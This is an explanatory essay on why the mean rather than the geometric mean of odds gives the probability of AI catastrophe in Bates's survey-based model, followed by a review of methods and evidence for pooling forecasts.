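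Risk analysts already know this. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, noted that people usually evaluate uncertainty with Monte Carlo analysis, drawing thousands of random cases as Bates did. But a few formulae and a desk calculator are enough for multiplicative models with lognormal uncertainties, which Slob called ubiquitous in risk assessment.

The approximation is rougher for AI risk than for pollutants because a probability can't exceed 100%. A lognormal distribution with a geometric mean of 1.6% and an s of 1.9 would put about 1.4% of its weight on risks above 100%. The real distribution is cut off at the top and has a longer tail at the bottom. Bates's figures are consistent with this, since the median was nearly twice the geometric mean of odds, whereas the median and geometric mean of a lognormal distribution are equal. With a long lower tail, the formula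 overstates the gap between the mean and the geometric mean. In the six-step example with answers between 10% and 90%, s is 1.39 and the formula predicts a ratio of 2.6, but the actual ratio is 2.3. The spread behind Bates's ratio of 6 is therefore probably somewhat wider than a factor of 7.

Another mismatch is that the formula uses the geometric mean of probabilities, while Bates reported the geometric mean of odds. Given a mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%, the geometric mean of probabilities can't have been above about 1.5%. That makes the ratio at least 6.5 and s at least 1.94, so the difference is small here.

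### One survey, three figures

Bates's three figures differ in which average they use and in whether the averaging comes before or after the multiplication.

| Result | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 18.7% | Take the geometric mean of odds of the answers to each question, then multiply the six results |
| 9.74% | Take the mean of the answers to each question, then multiply the six results |
| 9.65% | Multiply six randomly drawn answers, repeat 5,000 times, then take the mean |
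| 1.6% | Multiply six randomly drawn answers, repeat 5,000 times, then take the geometric mean of odds |

The two middle rows nearly agree, as expected from the identity for independent steps. The top and bottom rows apply the same kind of average in a different order, and their results differ by a factor of almost 12.

A model with two steps and two respondents shows why. One respondent gives each step a probability of 95% and the other gives each step 5%. Combining their answers in every possible way gives risks of 90.25%, 4.75%, 4.75% and 0.25%.

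| Average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply every combination, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 8% |

The order affects the geometric mean of odds, but not the mean or geometric mean of probabilities, because odds don't multiply along a chain of steps the way probabilities do. A probability of 95% has odds of 19. Two such steps in a row have a probability of 90.25%, which gives odds of about 9, not 19 × 19 = 361.

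The geometric mean of odds treats the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't symmetrically, so it is closer than the mean to whichever end of the scale the answers are near. If every value is below 50%, it is lower than the mean, and if every value is at least 50%, it is higher. For example, answers of 99% and 50% have odds of 99 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 9.95, which converts back to 90.9%, while the mean of the two answers is 74.5%.

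All six pooled answers in Bates's survey were above 50%, and four were above 70%, so before the multiplication the geometric mean of odds was above the mean on most questions. After the multiplication, about 95% of the simulated risks were below 50%, and the geometric mean of odds was below the mean.

Bates used the geometric mean of odds on the individual questions because a mean hardly distinguishes an answer of 99% from one of 99.99%, although the second respondent thinks the step is a hundred times less likely to fail. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the mean is 83.0% and the geometric mean of odds is 99.0%. That is a sensible way to respect confident answers if the question is how sure people are about one step. But when the step is part of a chain, raising its probability from 99% to 99.99% raises the final risk by only 1%, and preserving that small difference means nearly ignoring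 the respondent who answered 50%.

### Where the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from

Pooling the answers to each question with the mean instead of the geometric mean of odds lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 9.74%, a factor of 1.9. This is the same as lowering each of the six pooled answers by about a tenth, for example from 85% to 76%. The change comes entirely from the choice of average, since no simulation is involved.

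Letting the answers vary in the simulation then moves the expected risk only from 9.74% to 9.65%.

The remaining fall, from 9.65% to 1.6%, is a factor of 6. Both figures summarise the same 5,000 simulated risks, so the cause is again the choice of average. The factor reflects how much the respondents disagreed, because the two averages would be equal if they had all agreed. It does not mean that their disagreement reduced the expected risk.

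If Bates had used the geometric mean of the probabilities on each question, the product of those means would have been about 1.5% or lower before any simulation, and the simulation would have given about the same figure. Including uncertainty would then not have appeared to lower the risk, just as it doesn't when the mean is used throughout.

Ignoring uncertainty can still inflate a risk estimate if people asked for a best guess give the value they think most likely instead of the mean of all the values they consider possible. For a step that seems likely, nearly all the room for error is on the low side, so the mean is lower than the most likely value. In the example where nine respondents in ten answer 60% and one answers 1%, multiplying the most common answers gives 4.67%, while the expected risk is 2.51%. If people do answer this way, Bates is right that multiplying their best guesses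 overstates the risk.

But replacing each best guess with a mean corrects that error, and it lowers the survey's figure from 18.7% to 9.74%. The error can't justify the further drop to 1.6%, because the means already include the low answers at full weight.

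## Whether the mean is the probability of catastrophe

Suppose we take Bates's simulated risks at face value. Each of the 5,000 draws is a way the world might be, with its own risk of catastrophe, and we think they are all equally likely. The overall probability of catastrophe is then the mean of their risks, by the law of total probability.

### The law of total probability

If exactly one of several possible worlds is the actual one, then

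P(catastrophe) = P(world 1) × P(catastrophe in world 1) + P(world 2) × P(catastrophe in world 2) + …

The right-hand side is the mean of the risks, with each world weighted by how likely it is. A reader of Bates's essay used an election as an example. If we are 40% sure a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and 60% sure the chance is 45%, we think the candidate has a 55% chance, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55.

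The rule requires only that the weights be our own probabilities for the worlds, and that the risk in each world be the probability we would give to catastrophe if we knew we were in that world. The steps of the model don't have to be independent, and the distribution can have any shape.

If 5,000 planets were about to build AGI, each with one of the simulated risks, we would expect about 483 of them (9.65%) to suffer the catastrophe. A forecaster who used the geometric mean of odds would expect 80.

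The riskiest planets alone should have more than 80 catastrophes. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the simulated risks were above 35%, so those 380 planets should have at least 133 catastrophes between them. The overall risk is therefore at least 2.66%, even if every other planet is perfectly safe. About 5% of the simulated risks were 50% or higher, which raises the minimum to about 3.4%, above the 3% threshold for the Future Fund's largest prize.

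### Coins and bets

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the prizes, made the objection with a coin game. We flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, we flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands tails, the second coin lands heads 1% of the time. How likely is the second coin to land heads?

The chance of heads has to be 50%, because heads and tails are in the same position, and the mean of 99% and 1% is 50%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two chances add up to less than 20%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50%, since odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out. Bates averaged odds, so this game is no evidence against the 1.6%. The commenter agreed that using odds removed part of the problem.

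But the geometric mean of odds gives the right answer for this game only because the two coins are mirror images. The commenter's next game isn't symmetrical. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and we think both are equally likely. We win if both coins land heads, so our chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. We are offered a bet that pays $80 if we win and costs $20 if we lose, which is worth taking if our chance of winning is above 20%.

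| Average | Chance of winning | Expected result of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | Gain of $5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.0% | Loss of $11 |

The commenter's figure of 9.85% for the geometric mean of odds is the odds themselves, which convert to a probability of 9.0%. Both figures lead to the same wrong advice. If we played 1,000 times with a newly chosen coin B each time, we would win about 250 games and make about $5,000. If we kept the same coin B throughout, we would either make about $29,000 or lose about $19,000, which is still an average gain of $5,000. So the spread matters a great deal to someone planning a long series of games with one coin, but it doesn't affect the chance of winning the next game.

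A gambler who prices bets by the geometric mean of odds can lose money for certain. Suppose the gambler trades tickets that pay $100 if we win the game, and thinks $9 is a fair price for one. The gambler would also pay $49 for a ticket that is refunded unless coin B is the 98% coin, and $1 for a ticket that is refunded unless B is the 2% coin. Since B is equally likely to be either coin, the gambler will bet on which it is at even money. An opponent buys an ordinary ticket from the gambler, sells the gambler both conditional tickets, and bets the gambler $24 that B is the 2% coin. Whichever coin B is, the ticket payouts cancel and the gambler loses $16.

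| The gambler's cash | B is the 98% coin | B is the 2% coin |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the ordinary ticket | +$9 | +$9 |
| Buys both conditional tickets and gets one refund | −$49 | −$1 |
| Bets $24 on the 98% coin | +$24 | −$24 |
| Total | −$16 | −$16 |

The $100 payouts cancel, because the gambler owes $100 on one ticket whenever another pays $100. The gambler accepted every price as fair and still loses $16 whatever happens, which is the difference between $25 and $9. The loss disappears if the gambler sells the ordinary ticket for $25.

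The example shows that nobody can consistently hold all four opinions, even though there is no practical danger of losing money this way, since nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction. The weight and risk a person gives each world determine the overall probability, and the geometric mean of odds usually gives a different number.

### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is a common rule for scoring forecasts. If the forecast probability is q, the penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong receives a large penalty.

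To find the best forecast, we can work out the expected penalty. In a world where the risk is p, it is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Averaging this over all the worlds replaces p with the mean risk, m:

expected log loss = −m ln q − (1 − m) ln(1 − q)

The expected loss depends on the distribution only through its mean, m, because the penalty depends only on the forecast, q, and on whether the event happened. The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals m, so the best forecast is the mean. For someone who believes Bates's simulated distribution, a forecast of 9.65% has an expected log loss of 0.317, and a forecast of 1.6% has one of 0.414, about 30% worse. The mean is also the best forecast under the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

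A footnote in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* originally claimed that the mean gives fair odds for an ordinary bet with a fixed payout, but that the geometric mean of odds gives them when a scoring rule such as log loss determines the payout. A commenter asked why the best forecast under the Brier score wouldn't still be the mean. Bates could not reconstruct what the footnote was supposed to say, apologised, and added a note telling readers to ignore it.

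The geometric mean of odds does minimise something related. Treat the simulated risks as rival forecasts, and suppose that the true chance is q. Each rival p then has a higher expected log loss than a forecaster who knows the truth, and the excess is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The average excess is smallest when the log odds of q equal the average of the rivals' log odds, which means the odds of q are the geometric mean of theirs. This is a reasonable way to find a compromise between forecasters, but it measures how badly the rivals would do if the compromise were the true chance. The law of total probability instead assumes that one of the rivals is right and we don't know which.

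### What a probability of a probability means

Whether the law of total probability applies to the simulation depends on what the simulated risks are. They could be objective chances, like the bias of a coin, which is a physical property we can be unsure of just as we can be unsure of the coin's weight. One commenter doubted that AI risk has an objective chance, because objective chances seem to require a clear random mechanism, and some philosophers would limit them to quantum events. On that view, what we learn about AI changes our single probability, and there is no unknown objective chance for the distribution to describe.

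A more natural reading is that the worlds differ in facts we don't know, such as how hard it is to align an AI. In an example by titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, Harriet can't decide between three views. She gives 5% to the view that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and almost certainly kill everyone, 70% to a cautiously optimistic view with a 1% risk, and 25% to the view that current AI is mostly hype, with a risk of one in a trillion. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 5.7%, and most of it comes from the first view.

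If we take "almost certainly" to mean 99%, the geometric mean of odds for Harriet's three views is about 1 in 20,000. Yet she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that she lives in a world where nearly everyone is about to die. The extremely low risk on the sceptical view outweighs that chance, although whether that risk is one in a trillion or one in a million should hardly affect how worried she is.

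The distribution could also describe how our opinion might change as we learn more. The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed this idea for an imaginary reasoning robot. The robot had to search its entire memory each time it met a new problem, and Jaynes (2003), in *The Ap distribution and rule of succession*, looked for a way for it to store general conclusions instead of isolated facts. The solution uses a set of unusual propositions, one for every value of p between 0 and 1. For a claim A, the proposition A_p states that the probability of A is p regardless of any other evidence. The robot gives a weight to each A_p, and its probability for A is

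P(A) = ∫ p × weight(A_p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

This formula is the mean again. *The ap distribution* (criticalpoints, 2024) accidentally leaves out the factor p, and a reader pointed out that the integral would then always be 1.

The post compares two coins to show what the spread of an estimate adds to its mean. We know that one coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but we don't know which. Our probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both. For the fair coin, all the weight is on p = 0.5, and no run of flips will change that. For the other coin, half the weight is on p = 0 and half on p = 1, and after one flip we will know which is right. The mean is our current probability of heads, and the spread around it shows how much new evidence could change that probability.

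criticalpoints links this to a rule about learning. The average of the probabilities we might hold in the future, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each, equals the probability we hold today. Take a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose it has landed heads three times in a row. titotal uses this case and gets an 80% probability of heads on the fourth flip, which is the mean of the updated distribution. If the fourth flip is heads, our probability for the fifth rises to 83.3%, and if it is tails, it falls to 66.7%. Since 0.8 × 83.3% + 0.2 × 66.7% = 80%, we can't expect the fourth flip to move us in either direction on average.

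The geometric mean of odds for the same distribution gives a probability of 86%. We could check which is right by collecting a large number of coins, with every bias equally common, and keeping those that land heads on their first three flips. Those coins would land heads on the fourth flip 80% of the time.

Suppose that Bates's simulated risks are the estimates we might reach after a long research programme on the six steps. If our estimate today were 1.6%, we would expect the research to raise it to 9.65% on average. Anyone who expects that should raise their estimate now.

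Under the rule, our estimate can still move far from 9.65%. About half of the simulated risks are below 3%, so the research would probably lower the estimate by a lot, with a small chance of raising it to 50% or more. Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 10%.

Finally, the distribution could record disagreement between people, which is where Bates's numbers came from. The law of total probability applies to it only if we adopt the survey's spread as our own uncertainty and treat each answer as something that might be true. We might instead see the answers as opinions to combine, in which case the question is how to pool forecasts.

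Some writers would reject the exercise. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the probability of AI killing everyone has a different structure from the probability of a bridge collapsing. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, separates risk from uncertainty while criticising a model of AI existential risk. Someone who thinks we know too little to put weights on worlds can refuse to do so, but then has no distribution to average by either method, because 1.6% and 9.65% depend on the same weights.

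### The same risk sliced in different ways

Suppose we pick an urn at random from a row of urns, each holding 1,000 balls, and draw one ball from it. Of all the balls in the row, 10% are dangerous. The commenter who proposed the coin games pointed out that this 10% can be split between the urns in many ways.

| How the dangerous balls are arranged | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Chance of an urn with a risk below 3% |
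|---|---|---|---|
| Two urns, with risks of 9.9% and 10.1% | 10% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Two urns, with risks of 19% and 1% | 10% | 4.6% | 50% |
| Ten urns, one with a risk of 99.1% and nine with 0.1% | 10% | 0.3% | 90% |

Our chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10% in every row, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 10.0% to 0.3% as the dangerous balls become more concentrated. If we put each ball in its own urn, one urn in ten would have a risk of 100% and the others a risk of zero. The geometric mean of probabilities would be zero, and the geometric mean of odds would be undefined.

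The last column matters for Bates's main claim, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The chance of being in such a world also depends on how we divide the possibilities. That chance is informative if the worlds differ in some fact that we care about and might discover. For example, if one urn is the world where alignment is hard, we would want to know whether we have picked that urn. How much we could then do about the danger depends on which slices our actions can change, but that doesn't alter the 10%.

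Nobody chose the slices in Bates's simulation for a reason like this. Another commenter argued that a useful partition should divide the worlds according to real differences, and did not see why mixing survey answers would produce such a partition. The slices also leave out any uncertainty an individual respondent has.

If everybody in a survey answered 50% to all six questions, the simulation would give a risk of 1.56% every time, so every average would be 1.56%. But the respondents might all explain, when asked, that their 50% stands for an equal chance of 1% and 99%. If we put those two values into the simulation in place of the 50%, the mean risk is still 1.56%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about one in a million, even though the respondents have only given more detail and haven't changed their minds.

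So the 1.6% from the real survey has no fixed meaning as a risk. If Bates had let people give ranges, as some wanted, and their mean answers had stayed the same, the expected risk would not have changed, but the geometric mean would almost certainly have been lower.

### The Fermi paradox

The mean can be badly misleading in the problem that inspired Bates's method. Sandberg and colleagues asked whether we should be surprised to see no alien civilisations. Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% were above 100. If any of the estimates above 100 were certainly right, an empty galaxy would be practically impossible.

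They handled the uncertainty in two ways. They first mixed the published values for each factor at random, as Bates later did with the survey answers, and then replaced those values with their own judgement of what scientists know. The largest uncertainty was about how often life begins on a habitable planet, and they gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

| | Mixing published values | Their own judgement |
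|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

In the second column, the average galaxy has millions of civilisations, but the probability that we are alone in ours is 52%. When they also took into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations, that probability rose to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations they used. The lack of aliens is then not very surprising, so there is no paradox to solve.

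The mean of N is misleading here because N is a number of civilisations, whereas the question is about the chance that there are none. For a given N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N), which is not linear in N. Raising N from 100 to 100 million makes almost no difference, since the chance is practically zero in both cases. Lowering N from 1 to 0.01 raises the chance from 37% to 99%. The enormous values of N therefore dominate its mean but hardly affect the chance of an empty galaxy.

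To get the chance of being alone, we calculate e^(−N) for each possible N and take the mean of the results. This is the law of total probability, and Sandberg and colleagues define the chance the same way. For convenience, they report the share of the distribution where N is below 1, having checked that it differs from the mean by only about 1%. They warn against putting an average of N into the formula, but they still use the mean to average the probabilities.

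Bates's simulated risks are already probabilities of catastrophe, so they don't need converting with a formula like e^(−N). Taking their mean corresponds to what Sandberg and colleagues did, and it gives 9.65%.

Bates explained the paper's idea with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none, because the coin may have landed tails. A commenter replied that this doesn't carry over to uncertainty about probabilities. If God flips a coin to decide whether our risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, then our risk is 18%. Taking the mean of the probabilities also works in Alexander's example. The chance of having no aliens is 100% if the coin landed tails and 0% if it landed heads, so the overall chance is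 50%.

For some questions about AI, an average risk would be misleading in the way an average N is. Suppose that people build ten AGIs and that each has the same unknown risk of escaping control, either 1% or 19%, with equal weight on both. The mean risk is 10%, and ten independent systems with a risk of exactly 10% would have a 65% chance of at least one escape. But that chance is 9.6% if the risk is 1% and 87.8% if it is 19%, so the overall chance is 48.7%. Uncertainty about the shared risk therefore lowers the chance of at least one escape. We still found the answer by taking a mean, but of the probabilities of at least one escape. Bates's model has only one AGI, so uncertainty does not lower the risk in this way.

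### When the mean seems absurd

The most interesting argument against the mean is the paradox in the title of titotal's draft. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist has no idea, but when the journalist insists on numbers, the cosmologist gives a weight of 1% to each order of magnitude of risk, from between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ up to between 10% and 100%. The journalist takes the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist sees a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

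The cosmologist is appalled, since the median of the distribution is 10⁻⁵⁰. titotal then imagines a machine that would permanently remove the threat but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity. Going by the mean, the cosmologist should switch it on, but titotal would refuse. The worry is that the mean gives more weight to dangers that nobody can disprove than to dangers like asteroids, which scientists have studied.

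That worry is reasonable, but using a different kind of average doesn't address it. About nine tenths of the 1 in 230 comes from the 1% weight on a risk between 10% and 100%. A cosmologist who finds 1 in 230 ridiculous should lower that weight, but if they really think there is a 1% chance that the risk of shutdown is that high, 1 in 230 is not an exaggeration. A commenter on the draft similarly argued that the distribution expressed ignorance poorly because the result depends on an arbitrary lower limit.

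| Lowest risk the cosmologist considers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3% | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.43% | about 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.22% | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The mean depends on the lower limit, but the geometric mean depends on it far more. Moving the limit from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰ halves the mean and divides the geometric mean by 10⁵⁰. Neither number would be much use to a journalist, but the geometric mean is determined almost entirely by the arbitrary choice of limit.

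Two years later, titotal (2026) discussed a related problem, the optimizer's curse, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. When people rank causes by estimates that contain random errors, the top causes tend to be overestimated, and the ranking favours the most uncertain ones. This is a good reason to lower a high expected risk that somebody selected from many candidates, by an amount that depends on how error-prone the estimates are and how many there were. The geometric mean doesn't account for the number of estimates.

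### Bates's reply

Bates agreed that the mean was obviously better for the coin games, but saw no principled reason to prefer either average for the survey. Bates thought that both averages only partly describe the full distribution, and that we should be suspicious of anyone who thinks the mean is the better summary of every dataset. Bates described the preference for the geometric mean of odds as weak. Bates did not think the definition in terms of betting odds settled the question, because the fund had told entrants in its announcement that they need not share its conception of probability.

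Bates is right that a distribution contains more information than any average of it. The essay gives the example of a retailer who learns that the average person has 1.97 legs, orders trousers to match and sells none. The retailer's mistake was to use the mean to describe a typical customer. The mean would be the right figure for working out how many legs there are in a town of 10,000 people. Similarly, the median simulated risk of just under 3% describes a typical simulated world, while the mean of 9.65% is how often catastrophe would happen across all of them. The fund had asked how likely the catastrophe was, so it needed the mean.

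Another reader pressed Bates to say whether most respondents had given much too high probabilities for the individual steps or the risk was much higher than 1.6%. Bates chose the first, because the respondents had given single numbers for things they were unsure about. But the survey's mean answers, which already include the low ones, multiply to the same result as six steps of about 68% each. The steps would have to be about 50% each to give 1.6%. Someone who believes the 1.6% therefore has to think the steps are less likely than the survey's own distribution implies.

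Bates offered a more promising defence in reply to the commenter who proposed the coin games, suggesting that the choice of average depends on whether the numbers are still "forecast-y" after the simulation has mixed them, or have become "outcome-y". If they are like outcomes, the mean is appropriate. If they are still like forecasts, we can treat the 5,000 synthetic estimates as the opinions of 5,000 imaginary experts about one event, and there are serious arguments for combining experts' opinions with the geometric mean of odds.

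## When the geometric mean is the right way to combine forecasts

When forecasters disagree, each may have seen only part of the evidence, and all of their estimates may be wrong. If Ana puts the chance of some event at 10% and Ben puts it at 50%, someone who had seen all of the evidence might reject both numbers. We usually can't collect the evidence ourselves, so we look for a formula that combines the two numbers into one.

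The mean of Ana's and Ben's forecasts is 30%. The geometric mean of odds is 25%, since √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3. This small gap widens when someone gives an extreme answer. The researcher Jaime Sevilla, who has long recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts, imagined an outsider who says 10% and an insider with privileged information who says 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the insider's forecast were ten times lower, at 0.01%, the mean would barely change, to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 0.33%.

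### Updating before or after pooling

Sevilla's main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it has a property called external Bayesianity. This means the experts get the same answer whether they each update on a shared piece of evidence and then pool their forecasts, or pool first and then update the result.

Under Bayes' rule, new odds equal old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if it won't. Suppose Ana and Ben both learn a test result that occurs 90% of the time when the event will happen and 10% of the time when it won't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so Ana's odds rise from 1/9 to 1 (a probability of 50%) and Ben's rise from 1 to 9 (90%).

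| Average | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 75% |
| Mean | 79.4% | 70% |

The geometric mean of odds passes the test because multiplying both people's odds by 9 also multiplies their geometric mean by 9. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only one family of formulas passes. These formulas raise each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale them so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%. For Ana and Ben with equal weights, the event gets √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 and its absence gets √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671. Dividing each by their sum, 0.894, gives 25% for the event and 75% for its absence. With two outcomes and equal weights, this method gives the same result as the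 geometric mean of odds.

The property makes a group behave like one consistent person. Alex Mennen, who wrote *Average probabilities, not log odds*, replied to Sevilla that we shouldn't want it, because new evidence should also change how much we trust each forecaster. Before the test, Ana's forecast implied an 18% chance of that result (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and Ben's implied 50%. If we had thought them equally likely to be right, Ben should now get 0.50/0.68, or 73.5%, of the weight. With the new weights, the mean of their updated forecasts is 79.4%, the same as if we had averaged their forecasts before updating. So if we let the weights change, the mean also has the property, and the geometric mean of odds loses it.

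Mennen's reply is convincing if Ana and Ben have rival theories and one of them is correct. It is much weaker if they started from the same odds and saw different evidence, because both forecasts are then informative, and a result that surprises Ana doesn't discredit her evidence. In that case, the combined odds are the starting odds multiplied by each person's likelihood ratio, and the test result multiplies them by 9 again.

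### The nearest compromise

As the previous section mentioned, the geometric mean of odds is the compromise that minimises the experts' average excess log loss, or divergence. The normalised geometric mean does the same for any number of outcomes. Let expert i, with weight wᵢ, give outcome j the probability pᵢⱼ, and let the pool give it qⱼ. The average divergence from the pool to the experts is

D = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pᵢⱼ)

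Write gⱼ for the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for outcome j, Z for the sum of the g's, and rⱼ for gⱼ/Z. Then

D = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / rⱼ) − ln Z

The sum on the right is a divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the pool equals r, the normalised geometric mean. The smallest possible average divergence is therefore −ln Z, which is 0.112 for Ana and Ben.

The mean minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the experts to the pool. This is the previous section's result for log loss.

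Eric Neyman, who has studied pooling mathematically, offered an interpretation that doesn't depend on which expert is right. Someone could pick an expert at random and repeat that expert's forecast. With Ana and Ben, the expected log loss of this strategy is 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. Forecasting 25% instead gives a log loss of 1.386 or 0.288, which is about 0.11 lower in both cases, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. This improvement is the same −ln Z. With the Brier score, the mean, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement.

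Neyman argued that the choice of scoring rule and the choice of average both reflect whether we care about the difference between 1% and 0.01%. That difference matters a lot under both log loss and the geometric mean of odds. Neyman didn't conclude that we should pick an average to suit the scoring rule.

### Recovering the evidence behind the numbers

A better test of a pooling formula is whether it gives the probability we would reach if we had all the experts' evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found a setting where the geometric mean gives exactly that probability. In that setting, the experts start with the same probabilities, learn different true facts, and then announce their new probabilities for every possible state of the world.

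Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* illustrates this with two coin tosses. Two people each start by giving 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. One sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Together they know that the sequence is heads then tails. The normalised geometric mean gives that sequence 100%, because it is the only one that neither person has ruled out. The mean gives 1/3 to that sequence and 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, which their combined evidence rules out.

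The geometric mean succeeds here because one expert's zero overrides everyone else's answers, which critics count as a serious flaw. The override is right if the expert has learned that the outcome is impossible, but disastrous if the expert is just overconfident. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that a rule that ignored everything except the zeros would do equally well in this setting, and that anyone who announces all those probabilities has revealed their evidence anyway, so we could ask for the evidence instead.

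Pettigrew and Weisberg also examined people who have watched different samples, and the result is less favourable to the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two engineers start by treating every failure rate of a rocket as equally plausible. One watches 100 launches and sees 10 failures, and the other watches a different 100 and sees none. The first then puts the chance that the next launch fails at 10.8%, and the second puts it at 1.0%.

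| Method | Chance that the next launch fails |
|---|---|
| Using all 200 launches | 5.4% |
| Mean of the two forecasts | 5.9% |
| Geometric pool of their full distributions over the failure rate | 5.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two forecasts | 3.3% |

The middle two rows agree because of a theorem in the paper. When the samples are the same size and the starting distribution belongs to a common family that includes the one used here, pooling the distributions geometrically gives exactly the same next forecast as taking the mean of the two forecasts. So a theoretical case for geometric pooling of people's views about an unknown rate is also a case for taking the mean of their final probabilities, which are what surveys of AI risk collect.

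### Track records

Sevilla relied less on these theorems than on evidence that the geometric mean of odds predicts better. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or the median, and an extremised version did better still.

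Extremising means raising the pooled odds to a power above 1, which pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Mennen's essay gives an example of why this can help. Two experts start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and each drops to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by 3, so together they divide them by 9, and the right answer is 10%. Every kind of average gives 25%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 10%.

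Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's recommendation, tested several ways of averaging forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.121 | 0.380 |
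| Mean, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Mean, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the mean on both scores, but giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than changing the type of average. The geometric mean of probabilities scored slightly better than either, at 0.114 and 0.368. Simon M attributed this to Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that things would happen, which this average offsets by pulling probabilities down. When Sevilla reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no", the geometric mean of probabilities did much worse, and its advantage disappeared in a later rerun.

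Mennen had a similar explanation for the success of the geometric mean of odds. It usually gives more extreme results than the mean, and the forecasters in these datasets had been too cautious, so more extreme forecasts would have scored better. Sevilla tested this by extremising both averages, each by the amount that gave it the best score in hindsight. On 899 Metaculus questions, the log loss was then 0.350 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.355 for the mean, a gap of 0.005, compared with 0.022 before extremising. Most of the advantage therefore came from correcting underconfidence, which can also be done by extremising the mean.

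Neither dataset provides much evidence about catastrophes. About 36% of the events in the Metaculus questions happened, and Simon M's script used a scale from 1% to 99%, so it included no forecasts of one in a thousand or lower. The two averages differ most on forecasts that small.

A simulation by a commenter on Mennen's essay shows why the geometric mean might do well on ordinary questions. In the simulation, the probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up or down as news arrives. Each expert stops following the news at a random moment, and nobody knows who followed it longest. Forecasts near 0% or 100% tend to come from experts who followed it for longer, so they deserve more influence, and the geometric mean of odds gives them more. The geometric mean beat the mean across a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the news was more dramatic. Mennen first thought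 the model was flawed, then accepted that it worked.

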